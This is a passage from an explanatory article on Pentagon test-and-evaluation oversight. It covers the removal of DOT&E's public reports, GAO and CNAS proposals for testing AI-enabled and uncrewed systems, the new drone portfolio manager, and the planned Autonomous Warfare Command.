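The Pentagon justified the removal by saying that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American forces. That concern is reasonable for future reports, since AI models can now read thousands of pages and connect details that a human analyst would miss. But it is a poor reason to hide old reports, which any interested government has had years to download. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found that anyone who knew the removed files'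 addresses could still open them on 17 August, and it published its own archive.

POGO argues that the removal appears to break two laws. One requires an unclassified annual report free of distribution controls, and the other requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress on a public website. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to answer 26 questions about the office by 26 August. Terrill described their request five days after that deadline and didn't mention a reply. An official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft didn't say whether future reports would be public.

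DOT&E cannot stop programmes, so it depends on people reading its findings. LaPlante said that the office publishes its annual report, the press picks it up, and Congress then pays attention. Members of Congress still receive the reports, but journalists, voters and researchers can no longer rely on seeing them. Kamp and Malalla's study, for example, relied on the public reports, so extending it to the weapons now in development would be difficult.

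Some critics think the reports had already lost much of their value. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that reports under earlier directors showed which weapons were succeeding and which were failing, but that later reports mostly did not.

### Ways to test faster

Programmes can save time by testing differently as well as by testing less. In December 2025 GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with leading practices, such as involving testers early and testing in rapid cycles. It found that the policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which cover most weapon spending, largely omitted these practices. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to Warren and Norcross, it had acted on none of the 13 by August 2026.

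The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had made more specific proposals for AI and autonomy that March, two months before the DOT&E order. Its *Safe and Effective* (2025) first proposes identifying hard-to-test systems early. Officials would look for characteristics that make testing difficult, such as sensitivity to training data, instead of arguing over what counts as AI or relying on companies to declare it. These systems could then get extra money and oversight while mistakes were still cheap to correct. Contracts would also require companies to disclose which components use AI, so that testers would know before a trial began.

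Other proposals would reduce duplicated work. Two programmes may each build their own simulated seabed to test mine-search drones. CNAS wants the Pentagon to supply validated simulation tools that many programmes and contractors can share, possibly including models of enemy threats. Shared tools would cost less and make results easier to compare, but an error in a shared model would affect every programme that used it.

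CNAS also wants operators to work with developers from early in a programme, and testers, operators and engineers to keep revising their measures together. An operator working with the drone's developers might notice in the first month that sailors couldn't review 60 doubtful images a night. Software can learn tactics that score well but that its operators can't understand, so CNAS wants developers to consider early how the system will show operators the reasons for its actions.

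The proposal closest to the Pentagon's own case for speed is to relax test safety rules for uncrewed vehicles. Many of these rules protect people on board, and an uncrewed vehicle has none. Testers could accept a higher chance of losing a small drone over an empty range and run more trials each week. CNAS cautions that large uncrewed systems can still be expensive or dangerous to lose.

Most of these ideas move work to an earlier stage, so they need skilled testers from the start, which is hard to provide while cutting DOT&E's staff and contractors. Still, CNAS, GAO and the Pentagon's reformers agree on more than they appear to in public. They all want operators involved early and designs that can change quickly, and they disagree mainly about who should judge the results.

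### Who tests the new drone programmes

For many drones, the office that buys them may now also evaluate them. On 29 June 2026 Hegseth created the post of portfolio manager for uncrewed systems, which reports to the Deputy Secretary. The portfolio covers small and medium-sized drones, ground robots, most uncrewed vessels, autonomy software and defences against drones. It excludes programmes already classed as major. The administration requested roughly $74 billion for drones and counter-drone systems in fiscal year 2027, about three times the 2026 level, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar*.

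Under the Department of War memo, the manager decides when a system is ready for mass production and oversees its operational testing, with support from the services. The manager also approves programmes at their main decision points, directs their budgets, sets their safety certification standards and can halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. An executive board, which includes the service secretaries and two under secretaries, gives direction and advice. The memo doesn't mention DOT&E, which isn't on the board's initial list of members.

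The mine-search drone would fall within this portfolio, whose manager would coordinate with a separate manager for submarines. The navy's test agency would probably still run the trial, since the memo relies on the services for support. But the manager overseeing the trial would also be responsible for getting drones to the fleet quickly. The Deputy Secretary receives test outcomes every quarter and so would hear of a failure, but also leads the drive to buy more drones.

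The memo can't cancel DOT&E's legal duties. DOT&E would have to oversee operational testing of any new drone programme that grew large enough to count as major, and it can choose to oversee smaller programmes if it has the staff. Directive 3000.09's testing rules for autonomous weapons also apply however a service buys the weapon, although the portfolio manager now has a say in revising autonomy policy. The Department of War Office of Inspector General provides another outside check. In April 2026 its *Evaluation of the Military Services' Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026) began examining whether the services follow guidance on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. The task force that issued the guidance is now part of the drone portfolio.

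How this will work in practice is unclear. Nobody had been appointed to lead the office by early August, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. That month the navy created its own manager for robotic and autonomous systems, to work alongside the Pentagon's manager (Department of the Navy, 2026). As a result, three portfolio managers could have an interest in the mine-search drone.

Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 as a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts, is not yet operating. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners aim for a first operating capability by 1 October 2027. They intend to discuss its powers to buy equipment with Congress by the end of December and to propose a commander by 7 January. A new command of this kind needs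 a change in the law, although the planners wrote that the Secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress didn't act.

Vincent's account of the plan describes no arrangements for testing. A Senate bill from June 2026 would have allowed, but not required, the Pentagon to create a similar command with "special test and evaluation authorities". The House and Senate still had to agree on a text. If the new command gains the power to buy its own drones, it will need either its own test agency or an agreement to use one belonging to a military service.
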